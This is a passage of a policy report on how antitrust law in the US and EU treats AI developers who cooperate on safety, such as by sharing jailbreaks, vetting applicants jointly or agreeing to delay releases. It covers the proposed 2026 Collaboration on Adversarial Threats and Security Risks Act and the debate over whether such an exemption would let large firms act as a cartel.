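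Customers who lose money because of an illegal agreement can sue for three times their loss. If a joint delay costs customers $100 million, they can claim $300 million and collect all of it from one of the five developers. That developer has no right to make the other four pay their shares. The government can also prosecute, though it usually reserves criminal charges for clear-cut cartels.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements, so Anthropic and OpenAI were free to pause separately in 2026. A public offer to slow down if competitors do the same is riskier. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission took action against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, because its chief executive had used a call with investors to signal the terms on which it would stop undercutting its only rival. But developers may lobby together for a law that makes all of them wait, because the courts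 protect joint appeals to government.

### Four acts, from safest to riskiest

No court appears to have ruled on any of these acts by AI developers, so the ranking below is a judgement based on older cases.

| Act | Risk | Why | What would increase the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding repairs to open-source software | Very low | It improves a free product and restricts nobody | The donors agree not to make repairs on their own |
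| Sharing a jailbreak | Low | Each firm uses it to improve its own model | The firms also discuss prices, costs or launch dates |
| Using common vetting rules | Medium | It saves applicants paperwork but can shut customers out | The firms agree to refuse the same customers |
| Delaying a model together | High | It resembles a restriction of output | The delay isn't part of a wider project, such as joint testing |

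Common rules are risky because companies can use them against competitors. In the 1980s an American fire-safety association was considering whether to approve plastic conduit for electrical wires. Makers of steel conduit recruited new members to attend the annual meeting and vote against approval. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that they could be liable under antitrust law. AI developers could do something similar by agreeing that only hosted models with monitored users are safe enough for security work. There are decent reasons for such a rule, but it would exclude every developer of open models.

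A joint delay is easier to defend when it is a small part of a useful collaboration. For example, two developers that test each other's models might agree to wait two weeks for the tests to finish before releasing them. Companies affected by the same software flaw already agree on a date to publish their fixes, and the wait protects their own customers. Holland & Knight thinks a court would view developers more favorably if they funded safety research together but each decided when to release. This is sensible legal advice, but it doesn't solve the free-rider problem, because any of the developers can still release first.

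### What existing law protects

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research by the rule of reason. Members of a venture that notifies the government also owe only actual damages if they lose, so the $300 million claim would fall to $100 million. Developers could use the Act for a shared testing laboratory, but it generally doesn't cover agreements that restrict how members sell their own products, so it is little help with a joint delay. Just Security adds that the Act suits formal contracts, whereas a researcher who finds a dangerous jailbreak may need to call someone at another company that afternoon.

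Companies can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. The FTC offers similar opinions. In 2014 the department cleared a plan by the security company CyberPoint to let businesses share information about cyberattacks through its system. Such reviews often take months, and a favourable answer doesn't stop customers or state governments from suing. The agencies could answer faster. During the coronavirus pandemic, they promised to answer questions about joint public health projects within seven days.

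From 2000 until December 2024, the agencies also had general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which included a safety zone for groups with no more than 20% of a market. The leading AI developers together would probably have exceeded that, so they lost some reassurance but little protection when the agencies withdrew the guidelines. The agencies asked for comments on a replacement. RAND, a research organisation, and several other groups urged them to address AI security, but Just Security reported that they hadn't yet issued any guidance on it.

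The closest precedent is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Companies had been reluctant to warn competitors about attacks, so in 2014 the antitrust agencies announced that the law was no obstacle to legitimate sharing. Some companies remained nervous, so Congress exempted from antitrust law both sharing information about cyber threats and helping another company counter them. The exemption covers sharing a list of software flaws, and probably joint work to repair them. It less clearly covers sharing a jailbreak that makes a model write malware, and it probably does not cover sharing one that produces instructions for a biological weapon.

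In early December 2026, the 2015 Act was still in force, but a temporary spending bill in September had extended it only to 11 December, according to DiMolfetta (2026), *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*. The Act was originally due to expire in September 2025, and Congress has let it lapse twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House version of the annual defence bill would extend it to 2035. Congress was still negotiating the next spending bill in early December, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue*. Companies that plan to share threat information over several years therefore can't rely on the Act's protection.

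### The 2026 bill

On 23 July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced a House version on the same day. The bill would exempt some cooperation on six risks from antitrust law:

- China, Russia, North Korea or Iran steals, distils or weaponises AI in a way that seriously threatens national security.
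- AI gives substantial help to someone making or using a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure badly enough to threaten security or public health.
- The people responsible for an AI system lose much of their ability to monitor, contain or shut it down.
- AI improves itself or other AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above.
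- Somebody gains unauthorised access to AI and creates a substantial risk of any of the above, or does so for one of the four countries.

A jailbreak that helps a criminal attack a hospital would therefore probably qualify, whereas one that makes a chatbot insult customers would not.

The bill protects companies that exchange information or assistance, including software, data and staff, to deal with one of the risks. It also protects agreements between them to delay or limit the release, use, training or testing of AI. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, which Latta offered earlier to the House defence bill, covered exchanging information to coordinate such delays. The July bill goes further by expressly covering the agreement to delay itself.

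A company sued by a customer would have to show that it more likely than not acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of addressing a covered risk. The bill allows other motives only if they account for an insubstantial part of what the company did. This may be hard to prove for a joint delay in release, because a single email welcoming the extra time to catch up with a rival could defeat a developer's defence. Sharing a jailbreak is much easier to justify. The recipient must also use the information for security and have reasonable controls to limit other uses, such as copying a rival's training methods.

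Under the bill, developers planning a joint delay would first have to send the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division a written notice describing the risk and the proposed restriction. They wouldn't need approval, and the bill sets no waiting period or limit on the length of the delay. The notice would be secret, so a startup might never learn that its larger competitors had agreed to keep a model off the market.

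The Attorney General could ask a court to stop the cooperation. The court could do so if the companies failed to prove their purpose, or if the Attorney General showed that the cooperation would probably increase the covered risks overall, even if the companies had good motives. For example, American developers might withhold their flaw-finding models for a year from everyone, including hospitals, while a Chinese company publishes an equally capable one. Attackers would then have a tool that most defenders lack.

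The Office of Senator Banks (2026) describes the bill as narrow and says that it preserves the rules against price-fixing and monopolisation. However, the bill's list of conduct that remains forbidden, which includes price-fixing, dividing markets and boycotts, applies only to the clause on sharing information and assistance. The clause on joint delay has no such list, perhaps because an agreement not to supply a model resembles a boycott. That clause therefore relies mainly on the exclusive-purpose test to prevent abuse.

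The distinction also affects joint vetting of applicants. Developers could share evidence that an applicant had lied about its identity, but a court might treat an agreement to refuse that applicant as a boycott. They would be safer notifying the Justice Department and relying on the second clause, which covers limits on the "use" of AI.

The exemption could also make joint delays easier to enforce. Courts generally won't enforce an illegal agreement, so under current law a developer that released early could probably refuse to pay any penalty it had promised its partners. If the agreement were legal, the partners could sue for the money. But the bill wouldn't force anyone to join one.

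### Where the bill stands

Neither the Senate nor the House version had become law by early December. Both were with the judiciary committees in July, according to PolicySoup's pages *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026) and *H.R. 9914 (119th)* (2026), and neither appears to have moved since.

The sponsors could also use the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Senators had secured a narrow exemption in it earlier in the year, as Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. It isn't clear whether the exemption survived negotiations between the House and Senate. The final text was still not public on 4 December, although Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that it could appear within days.

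If the exemption isn't in the defence bill, its sponsors will probably have to start again in January, when a new Congress meets and unfinished bills expire. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says Democrats will then control both chambers. That may help Schiff and Whitesides. Whitesides also co-chairs a new group of House members from both parties who work on AI safety. But many of the new majority's leaders have promised to investigate technology companies and may not want to give them an exemption.

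### The case against an exemption

In September Amodei called for developers to slow down and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some conversations about safety. A few days later the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, replied that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. He argued that regulations make it harder for newcomers to enter a market, and that an exemption lets the established companies stop competing with each other. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* notes that he was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, reports that he also warned of "moat digging".

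Ferguson had reason to worry about a joint slowdown because it would reduce competition between model developers. In August he had called that competition "pretty ferocious" and cited the developers' nearly weekly releases as evidence, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). By October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown, as Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. This request went further than Amodei's narrow waiver, which makes the suspicion easier to understand.

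Smaller companies fear a cartel. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of Cohere, objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies" under an antitrust waiver. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some lawmakers also think a waiver could strengthen the largest developers. A startup may need to release early to attract customers and investors, while a company with billions in revenue can wait six months. Developers of open models have even more to lose, because the leading companies could agree that publishing weights is too dangerous and then press cloud companies not to host them.

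Other critics think an exemption is unnecessary. Several antitrust experts told reporters that existing law allowed coordination to prevent a catastrophe, and pointed to the agencies' earlier statement on cybersecurity. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said in September that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, and that they didn't need a waiver to discuss it. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) reports that he compared this work to aviation, where competitors have cooperated on safety for decades. OpenAI and Anthropic were also negotiating a contract to test each other's commercial models, according to Fladgate.

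Supporters of the bill reply that many researchers can't do what Lehane described. In a 2024 analysis quoted by Just Security, the Institute for Law & AI predicted that cautious company lawyers would stop ordinary employees from cooperating with their counterparts elsewhere. Senior executives can take expensive legal advice before they speak to a competitor, but an engineer at a startup usually can't. Legal risk has also made the Frontier Model Forum's members cautious. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues in a statement published by Office of Senator Schiff (2026) that if the legal risk disappears, companies "lose the excuse for staying silent".

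Lehane and the bill's supporters are partly talking about different things. Existing law probably allows developers to share jailbreaks and test each other's models, and a clear statement from the agencies would reassure most of their lawyers. An agreement among the leading developers to postpone their next models would be much harder to defend.

Just Security argues that the bill's safeguards make abuse very unlikely, and that small developers would get the same protection as large ones. The second claim is true, but it doesn't answer Gomez's objection, because an agreement can still hurt a startup that was free to join it but had no part in writing it. The bill would be easier to defend if joint delays expired after a few months unless the Justice Department approved an extension, and if the department published a summary of each notice.

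The government could coordinate some delays itself. Just Security gives the example of a recent executive order that asks developers to let the government examine new models for 30 days before release. Several companies might prefer to allow 90 days, but each could lose customers by doing so alone, and an agreement between them might be illegal. If Congress required 90 days of every developer, these companies wouldn't need an agreement, and their competitors couldn't gain by releasing sooner.

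### European law

An American exemption would not protect developers in the European Union, whose competition law covers agreements that affect its market wherever the companies are based. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements that restrict competition, and specifically lists those that limit production or technical development. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine because it had reported the agreement.

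The treaty also exempts an agreement if it improves products or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. In 1999 the Commission used this exemption to let washing-machine makers with more than 90% of European sales agree to stop making their least efficient models. It concluded that customers would save enough on electricity to make up for higher prices, and that the environment would benefit.

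AI developers would find these conditions harder to meet. A washing machine's electricity use is easy to measure, but nobody knows how many cyberattacks a six-month delay would prevent, and many of the people it protected would never have bought the model. If all the leading developers took part, they would also struggle to show that much competition remained. According to Fladgate, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, promised in September to discuss with developers how the EU could support a slower pace. She didn't promise an exemption. Companies normally have to decide for themselves whether an agreement qualifies, and the Commission can fine them up to 10% of their worldwide sales if they get it wrong.
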